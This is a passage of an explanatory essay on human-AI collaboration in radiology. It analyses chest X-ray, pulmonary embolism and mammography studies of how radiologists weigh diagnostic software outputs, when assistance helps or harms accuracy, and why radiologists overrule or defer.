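| Diagnostic standard | Share of radiologists with a lower AUC than the software | Change in average deviation with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, average above 50% (main analysis) | 78% | +0.3 points |
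| Expert panel, clear cases only | 61% | +0.7 points |
| Expert panel, average above 30% | 78% | −0.1 points |
| Expert panel, average probability | – | −0.6 points |
| Other participants, with clinical history | 43% | +0.8 points |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +1.9 points |

Whether the software is better than most radiologists depends heavily on whose answers count as correct. It is better when Mount Sinai's specialists supply the answers, but not when the participants themselves do. The average effect of assistance also varies with the standard, from a slight gain at best, when measured against the panel's average probability, to a clear loss when measured against the assessments of participants who saw only the X-ray.

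The clear loss is hard to interpret. Unaided radiologists reading the same X-rays probably make some of the same mistakes, so a standard built from their readings favours other unaided readings. Software that corrected a common mistake would move radiologists away from that standard. The same objection applies less strongly to the expert panel, whose members are more experienced and also saw the clinical history.

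The alternative yes/no standards agree with the main one in at least 88.9% of cases, but this is less reassuring than Agarwal and colleagues suggest. The panel marked only about 15% of the findings as present, so a standard that marked every finding as absent would agree with it about 85% of the time.

The panel and the participants differed more sharply over whether an X-ray was abnormal. Based on the panel's average assessment, 19% of the patients had an abnormal X-ray, compared with 51% based on the participants' average. Some of the measured error may therefore reflect different ideas of what is worth reporting.

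The breakdown by the software's probability depends less on the choice of standard than the average does. Agarwal and colleagues report the same overall shape with all of these standards, including when they use only the cases on which the panel was clear. That check matters because experts may also disagree about X-rays for which the software's prediction is uncertain. If the harm came only from cases where the panel's yes or no was close to arbitrary, excluding those cases should have removed it.

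### Other checks and limits

A radiologist who reads 60 or more X-rays for a study might become careless. To test whether motivation mattered, the researchers offered some participants in Designs 1 and 3, chosen at random, the chance to win $120 for accuracy. The offer had no detectable effect on accuracy, with or without the software. Participants who could win the bonus seemed to follow the software more closely, moving 5.4 points towards it, while the others moved 3.3 points. But when the researchers tested all four conditions together, the bonus had no significant effect on how close participants were to the software, so the difference may be due to chance.

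The participants also performed much like the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the X-rays for patient care. Both groups disagreed with the panel in about 19% of cases on the two main findings. For the wider set of findings that CheXpert covers, the comparison depends on how one treats findings that the original reports left uncertain. If these count as absent, the participants disagreed with the panel in 8.6% of cases and the original radiologists in 6.5%.

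Another check uses only the first condition that each radiologist encountered in Designs 1 and 2, before practice or fatigue could affect the comparison. The result doesn't differ significantly from the main one. But the check has only 5,100 observations, and the estimated effect of the software is +1.1 points with a standard error of 1.8, which is compatible with a substantial gain or loss.

The two main findings are broad categories, which the researchers chose partly because CheXpert gives a probability for each. Across all the findings with software output, the average effect is still close to zero, at +0.1 points. But most of these narrower findings are rare, so radiologists are right to give most patients a low probability, and the average deviation is small to begin with.

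Very few cases received a software probability above 80%, so when Agarwal and colleagues say that assistance helps if the software is confident, they mean confident that a finding is absent. The experiment provides little evidence about what radiologists do when the software is almost certain that a finding is present.

All the results come from one system, whose design is now seven years old. A better system might give more probabilities near 0% or 100%, leaving fewer cases in the middle range where assistance did harm. But radiologists might also trust it more and accept its remaining mistakes. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

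CheXpert's probabilities also appear to have been too high. In Design 1 they averaged 31%, about twice the rate at which the panel marked the two main findings present. Showing corrected probabilities might remove some of the harm in the middle range, but none of the four conditions tested this.

Finally, the radiologists knew they were reading old cases for research. They set sliders instead of writing a report, and they had to make treatment decisions that another doctor usually makes.

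### When both are unsure, or both are sure

Sorting the cases separately by the software's probability and by the radiologist's doesn't show whether assistance helps for a particular combination of the two. For example, assistance seems to help when the radiologist is unsure and to hurt when the software is unsure, so its effect when both are unsure is unclear.

Two invented sets of results show how little we can conclude from the separate breakdowns. Each of the four groups contains the same number of cases. The results are changes in average deviation, so a negative value is an improvement.

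| Who is unsure? | Possible result A | Possible result B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist | −14 points | −2 points |
| Both | +6 points | −6 points |
| Neither | +6 points | −6 points |
| Only the software | +2 points | +14 points |

In both columns, assistance improves accuracy by 4 points when the radiologist is unsure and reduces it by 4 points when the radiologist is sure. It also improves accuracy by 4 points when the software is sure and reduces it by 4 points when the software is unsure. These separate breakdowns would look identical for the two columns, but when the radiologist and the software are both unsure, assistance reduces accuracy in column A and improves it in column B.

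Agarwal and colleagues don't publish the joint breakdown in the main text or the appendix, but other researchers could calculate it from the readings, which are public in a dataset called Collab-CXR. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset. It covers 104 findings, and the public file has 2,717,728 rows, according to Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026). The X-rays are available from Stanford under a research agreement (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*).

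For the two main findings, Designs 2 and 3 contain 11,420 pairs of readings in which the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the software. The pairs come from only 68 radiologists and at most 324 patients, so in a joint breakdown, the groups in which the software was sure that a finding was present would be small. Anyone who sorted the pairs by the unaided reading would also have to account for regression to the mean.

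Agarwal and colleagues use both readings to estimate how the software's output should have changed the radiologist's assessment. They compare this with the change that would follow from treating the output as independent evidence.

| Change from treating the output as independent | Share of cases | Observed change in average deviation with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
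| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Assistance improved accuracy considerably in a quarter of the cases and reduced it by a smaller amount in the rest, so the average effect was close to zero. The losses occurred where dependence neglect could do harm. But each group mixes cases in which the radiologist was sure and unsure, so the table doesn't supply the missing joint breakdown. The researchers also used the unaided reading to form the groups, so noise in that reading may have exaggerated the differences between the groups.

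## Why can an unsure radiologist be misled by an unsure system?

For a rare finding, a stated confidence of 30% should be a warning, even though it means the finding is probably absent. The expert panel marked only about 15% of the main findings in the experiment as present, so a patient whose true probability is 30% is twice as likely as usual to have the finding. A radiologist who treats the number as new evidence will become more suspicious. That is a mistake if the software arrived at 30% because of the same hazy patch that had already made the radiologist unsure.

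Agarwal and colleagues found signs that the two readings share evidence. Among the cases the panel had marked absent, and also among those marked present, the radiologists' unaided estimates were higher where CheXpert's probabilities were higher. Independent readings would show no such pattern. Some of it may come from reducing the panel's estimates to yes or no. A case the panel put at 45% counts as absent, just like one at 2%, but both the radiologist and the software will probably give the 45% case a higher number. Still, it would be surprising if they shared no evidence, since they were reading the same X-rays.

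### From 30% to 40%

Take the hospital where 10% of patients have pneumonia, and where the radiologist and the software both put one patient at 30%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists give the software's evidence a weight (*b*) of 0.26 and their own a weight (*d*) of 0.88, and that they treat the two as independent. The radiologist's new log-odds are then

0.26 × 1.35 + 0.88 × (−0.85) = −0.40,

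which converts to a probability of 40%. The radiologist started just below the one-third threshold and is now above it, so the patient gets a follow-up. If the software only repeated what the radiologist had seen, the correct probability is still 30% and the follow-up is a mistake.

A little new evidence would be enough to justify the follow-up. Suppose that, among patients who look alike to the radiologist, a score of 30% is 1.2 times as common in those with pneumonia as in those without it. The correct probability is then 34%, and follow-up is the right decision. Follow-up is therefore a mistake only if the system's evidence overlaps almost completely with the radiologist's, or if the score should have lowered the estimate. In the earlier example where the correct probability was 18%, 68 patients had these readings. Following up all of them causes 56 units of harm, compared with 24 for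 following up none.

A middling score matters most to a radiologist who is already close to the threshold. The table applies the same weights to other starting points at this hospital.

| Radiologist's unaided estimate | Estimate after seeing a score of 30% | Lowest score that leads to follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 93% |
| 20% | 30% | 46% |
| 30% | 40% | 12% |

A radiologist who starts at 10% needs a score of 93% before recommending follow-up, while one who starts at 30% needs only 12%, barely above the base rate.

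The one-third threshold comes from the radiologists' own choices. Agarwal and colleagues compared the probabilities the radiologists reported with the follow-ups they recommended, and inferred how they weighed the two kinds of error. In the median estimate, a false positive counts 0.49 times as much as a false negative, which gives a threshold of 33%. The middle half of the estimates runs from 0.27 to 1.26, which gives thresholds from 21% to 56%. Some radiologists would therefore have followed up this patient without the software, and others wouldn't have done so even at 40%.

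According to the theory in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, better software would reduce the problem. The benefit of assistance is the value of what the software adds, minus the loss from misusing it. Suppose the initial belief has a precision of 1, the human's evidence has a precision of 2, and the human already has three quarters of the software's information. Working alone, the human has an expected loss of 0.333. Software with a precision of 1 raises the loss to 0.344, because the human counts so much old evidence twice. Software with a precision of 2 lowers it to 0.320, because it also adds more new evidence. However, this result is about systems that are weak overall, and a good system can also give a middling score.

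### How the researchers estimated the weights

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from the 11,420 pairs of unaided and assisted readings in Designs 2 and 3. The unaided reading measures the radiologist's own evidence, and the assisted reading shows the radiologist's judgement after seeing the software's output. They still needed to know how much evidence the radiologist saw in that output, so they tried three answers, which differ in what the radiologist takes into account.

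| What the radiologist takes into account | *b* | *d* | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap: the software's output counts as independent evidence | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| The overlap between the two readings of this finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| The overlap across all the patient's findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

A radiologist who followed Bayes' rule would fit the bottom row with both weights equal to 1.

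In the no-overlap version, the software's evidence is easy to calculate from its probability and the base rate. The other two versions require the correct probability given both readings. Agarwal and colleagues estimated it with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. For each patient, they used trees fitted only to other patients.

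Because a single reading contains some random error, the researchers also used other radiologists' readings of the same patient. They chose the weights that left the model's errors as unrelated as possible to those readings and to the software's output. The J-statistic measures how much of that relationship remains, so a lower number means a better fit. The no-overlap version fits clearly best, and statistical tests reject both alternatives in its favour (p < 0.001). With a different fitting method, it has the same weights and again fits best. It also fits best in an analysis, not registered in advance, of all the findings for which radiologists saw a software probability, with a J-statistic of 7.36 against 31.76 and 32.62.

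The two versions with overlap assume that the radiologists' reported probabilities capture everything the two readings share, an assumption nobody can check directly. The main estimates also give every radiologist the same weights, although separate estimates for each radiologist centre on similar values.

A further difficulty is that the radiologists reported an average probability of 23%, well above the panel's 15%. Suppose a radiologist reports 30% for a group of patients of whom only 15% have the finding, and the software adds no information. The trees will correctly predict 15%. But the method measures the software's evidence as the difference between the trees' prediction and the radiologist's report, so it attributes the whole drop from 30% to 15% to the software. A radiologist who doesn't lower their estimate to 15% then seems to be ignoring the software.

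Agarwal and colleagues partly answer this by repeating the comparison with corrected versions of the radiologists' unaided probabilities. The no-overlap version still fits best by a wide margin (93.22 against 551.42 and 419.87). But the weights change to 0.60 for the software and 0.64 for the radiologist's own evidence, so the underweighting almost disappears. The evidence that radiologists neglect the overlap is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they give the software too little weight.

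### Do the losses fall where the model puts them?

If radiologists treat the software's output as independent, we can predict which readings it should make less accurate. The table compares the observed results for the three groups of readings described earlier with what different readers would have achieved. Changes are in percentage points of average deviation from the panel's answer, so negative numbers are improvements.

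| Update from treating the output as independent | Share of readings | Observed | Model with neglected overlap | Model with underweighting only | Correct reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −1.8 | −14.3 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | +2.3 | −6.0 | −8.5 |

Multiplying each observed change by its share of readings gives −2.4, +1.7 and +0.9 points. These add up to a loss of about 0.2 points, so the gains and losses roughly cancel. The same weighting gives the correct reader an improvement of about 7.7 points. Some of that improvement would come from correcting the radiologists' own high estimates, so the figure overstates the value of the software's information.

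Only the model with neglected overlap predicts all three signs correctly. Underweighting alone can't explain why accuracy fell in the group where the update goes in the wrong direction. But the neglected-overlap model gets the sizes badly wrong. It predicts an improvement of 1.8 points in the top row, where the radiologists improved by 9.5, and almost no change in the middle row, which contains half the readings. Regression to the mean could account for some of the difference.

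Sorting cases only by the software's probability avoids that problem. When CheXpert gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists reported higher probabilities with the software than without it. A radiologist who combined the software's probability with their own judgement correctly would, on average, have reported lower ones. One who only underweighted the software would also have lowered their probabilities, but by less. The model in which radiologists neglect the overlap between their own information and the software's reproduces both the increase and the loss of accuracy in this range.

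### Other explanations

Fear of liability is one alternative explanation. A radiologist who misses a cancer may be sued, and the software's score might later be used as evidence that they were warned. To be safe, a radiologist would raise their estimate when the software's number is higher and never lower it. The simplest way to do this is to report the larger of the two numbers.

Agarwal and colleagues reply that no such rule could lower a radiologist's estimate, yet the radiologists did revise downward on average when CheXpert was confident that a finding was absent, which made them more accurate. The researchers' own model also fits the data better than the "take the higher number" rule. This evidence rules out a radiologist who never revises downward, but not one who does so less readily than upward, so a weaker form of defensive reading could still be part of the explanation.

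The radiologists may instead have reasoned well from a mistaken idea of what the score meant. Most participants thought well of the software, and only 16% considered it inaccurate in the closing survey. The instructions said that it used only the X-ray, so participants had some reason to expect its evidence to overlap with their own. But one of the comprehension questions asked whether a probability of 80% means that the software predicts the finding in 80 cases out of 100. The expected answer was presumably yes, which would encourage radiologists to treat the scores as accurate probabilities. Since the scores appear to have been too high, radiologists who did so would have overestimated the risk.

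Radiologists raised their estimates for scores between 20% and 40%, which suggests they were not simply adding the software's log-odds to their own. That method ignores the base rate and treats every score below 50% as evidence against the finding, so it would have lowered their estimates. In the 30% case, it gives 16%.

A simpler rule fits the results better. A radiologist who starts at 10% and sees a score of 40% might move part of the way towards it, for example to 18%. They wouldn't need to know the base rate or work out what counts as new evidence. This rule would lower estimates when the score is near zero and raise many of them when the score is in the middle. If the middling scores are too high, it would also make the radiologist less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues don't include this rule among the models they compare.

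Radiologists who move towards the score and radiologists who neglect the overlap would respond differently to a score that is above the base rate but no higher than their own estimate. Suppose a radiologist at the hospital with a 10% base rate starts at 40% and the score is 30%. Moving towards the score would lower the radiologist's estimate, whereas the fitted model predicts a rise to 50%, because 30% is well above the base rate. The public data contain pairs of readings like these, so researchers could check whether radiologists raise or lower their estimates. The answer would affect the remedy, because corrected scores would help a radiologist who simply moves towards the score more than one who counts the same evidence twice.

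### More follow-ups

If middling scores push radiologists over their thresholds, follow-up recommendations should become more common. Patel found a small increase in the same data. The odds of recommending treatment or follow-up were 1.06 times as high with both the history and the software as with the history alone (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.11). If radiologists would otherwise recommend follow-up in 31% of cases, that is about one extra recommendation per 100 decisions. With the software but no history, the odds were 1.12 times as high as with the history alone, but that comparison also removes the history, so it doesn't isolate the software's effect.

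The overall increase combines opposite effects. Patel divides the results at the median of the AI's confidence, which is apparently its stated probability. Below the median, the odds of recommending follow-up were 0.88 times as high when radiologists had the software and the history as when they had the history alone. At or above the median, the odds were 1.56 times as high. The drop below the median is further evidence that radiologists don't only revise upward. But radiologists who used the software perfectly would also recommend more follow-ups when its confidence was high and fewer when it was low, so the pattern doesn't show that the extra follow-ups were mistakes. Patel's results come from a short abstract that doesn't report how many of the extra follow-ups the panel would have supported.

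Other software has produced extra false positives too. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a prospective study of four commercial chest X-ray systems at the Technical University of Munich. None consistently made radiologists more accurate, and some increased false positives, although most of the radiologists became more confident. The article warns of automation bias, but double-counting could equally explain the extra false positives.

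How much harm researchers find also depends on the cutoff they use to judge accuracy. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* counts a radiologist as correct when the reported probability falls on the same side of 50% as the panel's average. By that measure, accuracy across 15 findings was 0.52 percentage points higher with the software (90.61% against 90.09%). Some of this gain could come from the second look that radiologists took in Design 3. The measure also misses the error in the 30% case, because a radiologist who moves from 30% to 40% stays below 50% and counts as equally accurate, even though the patient now gets a follow-up.

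### Is it worse when both are unsure?

Radiologists who were unsure gained from the software on average, though regression to the mean may have exaggerated the gain. This fits the mechanism described here, because the software is often sure when the radiologist isn't. For example, if the radiologist starts at 30% and the software gives 2%, the radiologist goes down to 23% under the estimated weights. That is an improvement if the software is right, though a reader who combined the two estimates correctly might go much lower. Under this mechanism, the software should harm an unsure radiologist only when it is also unsure and has little to add.

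Without results broken down by both the radiologist's and the system's confidence, we can only infer that radiologists lose accuracy when both are unsure. The inference rests on the loss at middling scores and on a model that explains that loss. The losses in cases where radiologists updated in the wrong direction don't confirm it, because such updates can also happen when both are confident. For example, both may give a low probability based on the same clear lung, and the radiologist may then go even lower when the correct probability is slightly higher.

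The loss at middling scores might come entirely from radiologists who were already sure that the finding was absent, even if unsure radiologists gained from seeing the same scores. The average reported probability was only 23%, so many readings could have been near zero. When the software gave 40%, some of the radiologists had probably been sure that the finding was absent. If they were right, raising their estimates made them less accurate.

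## What goes wrong when radiologist and system are both sure but disagree?

When the radiologist is sure that a finding is present and the software is sure that it is absent, the radiologist can err by overruling software that is right or by deferring to software that is wrong. The chest X-ray experiment points mainly to the error of overruling, whereas studies of mammography have found that radiologists often defer to software that is wrong.

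### 75% against 5%

Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients have a certain finding. For one patient, the radiologist's unaided estimate of the probability of the finding is 75%, and the software's is 5%. Both are calibrated, and their evidence is independent.

The radiologist's 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The software's 5% is odds of 1 to 19, while the odds for the hospital's patients as a whole are 3 to 7. This score is therefore about 8.14 times as common in patients without the finding as in patients with it. Dividing the radiologist's odds of 3 to 1 by 8.14 gives odds of 0.37, or a probability of 27%. That is below the one-third threshold, so the patient should not get a follow-up.

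A radiologist with the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated would arrive at log-odds of

0.26 × (−2.10) + 0.88 × 1.10 = 0.42,

which converts to 60%, and would order the follow-up. The table shows what this costs for every 100 such patients, of whom 27 have the finding. As before, a miss counts as 2 units of harm and an unnecessary follow-up as 1.

| Who decides | Estimate | Follow-up? | Harm per 100 patients |
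|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist unaided | 75% | Yes | 73 |
| Radiologist with the software | 60% | Yes | 73 |
| Software alone | 5% | No | 54 |
| Best combination | 27% | No | 54 |

The assisted radiologist does worse than the best combination and the software alone, but no worse than without the software. The radiologist's estimate moves in the right direction, but not far enough. The weight of 0.88 on the radiologist's own evidence doesn't change this. By itself, it would move an estimate of 75% only to 72%, and one of 5% only to 7%, which isn't enough to push a confident radiologist's estimate across the threshold.

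If we swap the numbers, so that the radiologist starts at 5% and the software gives 75%, the correct answer is again 27%. The radiologist now reports 11% and orders no follow-up, which is the right decision. But if the software gives 95%, the correct answer rises to 70%, while the radiologist reports only 17% and still orders nothing. For every 100 such patients, ordering nothing causes 140 units of harm, compared with 30 for following them all up. Dismissing a very confident positive can therefore be the most harmful kind of overruling. The experiment also provides the least evidence about this kind, because CheXpert rarely gave a probability above 80%.

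There are plenty of cases at the low end of the scale. When CheXpert gave a finding a probability below 20%, radiologists who saw its output came closer to the panel's answer than they did unaided, but Agarwal and colleagues found that CheXpert alone came closer still. Part of its lead may come from their measure, which favours low probabilities. Even so, the result is what we would expect if radiologists gave a confident negative some weight, but less than they should.

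### When the radiologist should overrule

The answer of 27% depends on the two readings being independent. Suppose instead that the radiologist sees everything in the image that the software responds to, and also reads the patients' histories. The software gives 1,000 patients a 5% chance of having the finding, and 50 of them have it, so the software is perfectly calibrated. Forty of the 1,000 have a history that points strongly to the finding, and 30 of them have it. For these 40 patients the radiologist's estimate of 75% is correct, and the software's 5% should not change it, because the radiologist has already taken account of the image. The estimated weights would still lower the radiologist's estimate to 60%, but the low weight on the software keeps it high enough for these patients to get the follow-up they need.

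Radiologists have information that CheXpert lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that, within each range of CheXpert's probability, radiologists gave higher estimates for cases where the panel marked the condition present than for those where it marked the condition absent. Their estimates could not have separated the two groups if CheXpert's probability had reflected everything the radiologists knew.

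A second good reason to overrule the system is that the image is unlike those its developers used for training. The software will still produce a number for a badly exposed X-ray or an unusual patient, and that number may be close to 0 or 1. The experiment is a poor test of how radiologists handle such cases, because the researchers removed children and poor-quality images from the sample. Equipment can also change while the software stays in use. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers might overlook a change in performance after an update to the mammography machine or the AI system.

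Poor calibration is the third. If 20% of the patients who receive a score of 5% actually have the finding, the correct probability in the 75%/5% case is 64%, and the radiologist is right to order the follow-up. A much smaller error would also reverse the decision, because follow-up becomes the better choice once the true frequency among these patients exceeds about 7%. A radiologist would need very good evidence about the software's low scores to know whether it does. CheXpert's probabilities seem to have been too high on average, and if that also holds for its lowest scores, overruling them was harder to justify than it would have been if the scores were accurate.

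### How often radiologists overrule software in practice

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. Eight sites of a large academic health system began using it between August 2019 and July 2022. The software analyses CT scans that doctors order for suspected clots and outputs yes or no. A yes moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and brings up a bright orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. A no produces only a grey indicator. Neither output shows the radiologist the software's confidence.

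Radiologists diagnosed an embolism in 84% of the scans that the software flagged, and agreed that there was none in 97% of the others. These averages count each radiologist equally. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative outputs more readily than positive ones, but the shares of all scans suggest a different interpretation.

| | Radiologist diagnosed embolism | Radiologist did not |
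|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the scan | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| Software did not flag it | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Radiologists overruled about as many positives as negatives, but the rates of agreement differ widely because the software flags only about one scan in ten. A radiologist who ignored the software would still agree with most of its negatives, since most patients have no clot. We can't tell how much of the agreement is due to the software, because the vendor supplied outputs only for scans made after each site had started using it. There is no earlier period in which to compare the software with radiologists who couldn't see its output.

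Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the software's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate was roughly stable. The rate at which they diagnosed a clot the software had not flagged stayed at 2–3%.

The fall in rejections could be good or bad. If 88 of every 100 flags are correct, radiologists who rejected 30 were dismissing at least 18 real clots, and by rejecting only 12 they may have stopped doing so. But if only 70 are correct, radiologists who reject 12 are accepting at least 18 false alarms. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had no independent diagnosis for these patients, so they can't tell which happened. They mention learning, automation bias and fear of liability as possible explanations. The mix of sites also changed, because five of the eight joined after the first year, and the vendor improved the interface over the same period.

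Agreement therefore doesn't measure accuracy, and neither do the other results. Radiologists diagnosed an embolism in 10.1% of scans before the software was introduced and 10.3% afterwards, and patient mortality was roughly unchanged. An equal number of new correct and new incorrect diagnoses would look the same as no effect. The researchers plan to estimate the effects on diagnostic skill and patients' health in later work.

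Radiologists differed widely in how often they rejected flags. In the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost none, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Some of this spread must be chance, because the median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, so one year's rate may depend on six or seven flags. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, and years of experience made no clear difference.

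The software also recorded how often radiologists hovered over the key image before signing the report. Those who did so for about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the flags. Agreement was only 81% both among those who rarely looked and among those who looked at nearly half. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely looked bypassed the software, while those who looked most often examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. If so, radiologists who ignore the software can overrule it as often as those who pay it the most attention.

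### What the follow-up scans showed

A second scan might show whether the radiologist or the software was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had software output, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The radiologist and the software had disagreed about the first scan in few of these 1,375 patients. The published percentages are consistent with about 48 patients in whom only the radiologist had found a clot and about 26 in whom only the software had.

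| Result of the second scan | At first, only the radiologist found a clot | At first, only the software found a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Both found no clot | 54.2% | 65.4% |
| Both found a clot | 14.6% | 30.8% |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 31.2% | 3.8% |
| Only the software found a clot | 0% | 0% |

Second scans of a few dozen patients can't show whether most of the radiologists' lone diagnoses were wrong, or whether the radiologists were right to reject most of the software's flags. A radiologist who diagnoses a clot will usually start treatment, and the clot may be gone by the second scan. Even when the radiologist and the software had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on the second only 36% of the time. A clot on the second scan may also be new. Doctors chose which patients to scan again, and the radiologist could see the software's output the second time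 as well.

The clearest difference is that in about 15 of the 48 cases, radiologists repeated a diagnosis that the software had twice failed to support, whereas none of the 26 rejected flags led to a second rejected flag. The repeated diagnoses show that some radiologists hold to their own view, but not that the view was right.

### Yielding to software that is wrong

To study yielding, researchers need cases where they know the software is wrong, which they can get by planting errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard grades for how suspicious a mammogram looks, after a supposed AI system had suggested a category for each one. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions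 were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The differences are very large, and experience reduced but did not eliminate them. However, the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the results compare readings with right and wrong suggestions and don't show how accurate the radiologists would have been unaided. The mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been somewhat harder to read anyway, though they would have to be much harder to explain a fall of 60 points.

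Radiologists deferred to the software less often in a simulation in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers deliberately made the software's advice wrong in some cases. The radiologists followed this wrong advice 36.1% of the time when it came without an explanation, according to a summary of *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*.

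Planted errors may differ from those that real software makes. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) therefore used a commercial product, Lunit, and selected cases in which it had made its own errors. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the software and then read the same ones with it six weeks later. Cameras tracked their eyes both times. The software marked any region that it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion.

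The diagnostic standard was pathology or three years of follow-up, which is firmer than a panel's opinion. By that standard, 40 of the women had cancer. The software correctly marked 26 of the cancers and missed the other 14. It also wrongly marked 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

| Cases | Measure | Unaided | With the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the software missed | Median sensitivity (share of cancers the reader found) | 71% | 39% |
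| 14 normal mammograms the software marked | Median specificity (share the reader correctly cleared) | 21% | 39% |

The typical reader found 10 of the 14 missed cancers unaided. Six weeks later, the same readers typically found only five or six with the software.

When the software wrongly marked normal mammograms, readers still cleared more of them with the software than without it. The scores may help explain this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal case with marks scored at 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious there unaided, but only two did so with the software. The study counted the software's marks as false positives, but a reader could reasonably have taken a score of 10% or 35% as reassurance. So this result doesn't show what readers do when the software gives a healthy woman a high cancer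 score.

The readers may simply have become more reluctant to recall women for further tests. That would also explain both rows of the table, because they would find fewer cancers and clear more normal mammograms. All ten readers had the software in the second round, so the study can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of reading the cases again.

The eye tracking gives some evidence that the software was responsible. On the cancers it had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 when they read unaided. Taib and colleagues also found slightly shorter fixations on the normal mammograms with false marks. Correct suggestions did not change how readers looked, they write in a discussion passage that Hall quotes. But the differences are small. Readers took roughly half a minute over a mammogram, so 0.03 fixations per second is about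 one fewer pause per mammogram. It is hard to see how that alone could make readers miss four or five more cancers out of 14. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

Like the other mammography studies, this one doesn't show how sure the readers had been. A reader who narrowly decided to recall a woman counts the same towards sensitivity as one who was certain she had cancer. The results could fit the weights estimated in the chest X-ray experiment, which imply that unsure readers will yield often and sure ones rarely. Testing this would require recording each reader's confidence before they saw the software's output.

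### Can radiologists underweight software and still follow its mistakes?

In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists seemed to give the software too little weight, although this estimate depends on how one treats the radiologists' calibration. In the mammography studies, many readers made errors they would otherwise have avoided because they followed the software. Both can be true, because following a wrong output doesn't prove that a reader gave it too much weight.

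In the earlier example of a hospital where 30% of patients have the finding, suppose the radiologist gives each of 1,000 patients a 40% probability of having it and the software gives each 5%. If the evidence is independent, the correct probability is about 8%, so 76 of these patients have the finding. Unaided, the radiologist follows up all 1,000. With the software and the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate drops to 29%, below the threshold for follow-up, so none of them gets one. The harm falls from 924 units to 152.

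Suppose a researcher studies only the 76 patients for whom the software was wrong. Among them, the radiologist's sensitivity drops from 100% to zero. This is automation bias in the usual medical sense, even though the radiologist gave the software too little weight and made the same decision as a reader who follows Bayes' rule.

Radiologists therefore can't benefit from the software's correct outputs without losing some accuracy when it is wrong. How much loss is acceptable depends on how common the errors are. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed, which made up 35% of the cancers in their test set. If the software missed 10% of cancers in practice, a 32-point fall in sensitivity on those would reduce overall sensitivity by about 3 points, and a 4-point gain on the other 90% would more than make up for it. In another mammography study, by Jesse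 Gommers and colleagues, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with software, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*. They looked longer at the lesions and covered less of the breast, according to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. Searching this way would make radiologists more accurate when the software marks the right place, but less accurate when it doesn't.

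The studies also differ in what the software showed and in what the researchers compared.

| Study | Software output | Source of the wrong outputs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray experiment | A probability for each finding | Real errors, at the rate at which they occurred in the sample | Readings with and without the software |
| Pulmonary embolism study | A yes/no flag with a heat map | Real errors, which nobody identified | The radiologist's diagnosis and the software's output |
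| Dratsch's mammography study | A suggested category | Errors planted by the researchers | Right and wrong suggestions |
| Taib's mammography study | Marked regions with scores | Real errors, deliberately over-represented | The same cases before and with the software |

A slider records every partial change in a radiologist's estimate, whereas a recall decision or a choice of category records only the changes that cross a boundary. Suppose the boundary for recall lies between 30% and 35%. If researchers see only the decision, a radiologist who moves from 75% to 60% seems to have ignored the software, and one who moves from 35% to 30% seems to have followed it. Both may have given it the same modest weight. Researchers who use a slider will therefore find that radiologists move part of the way towards the software's answer, while those who record yes/no decisions will find that some radiologists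 seem to ignore the software and others seem to defer to it.

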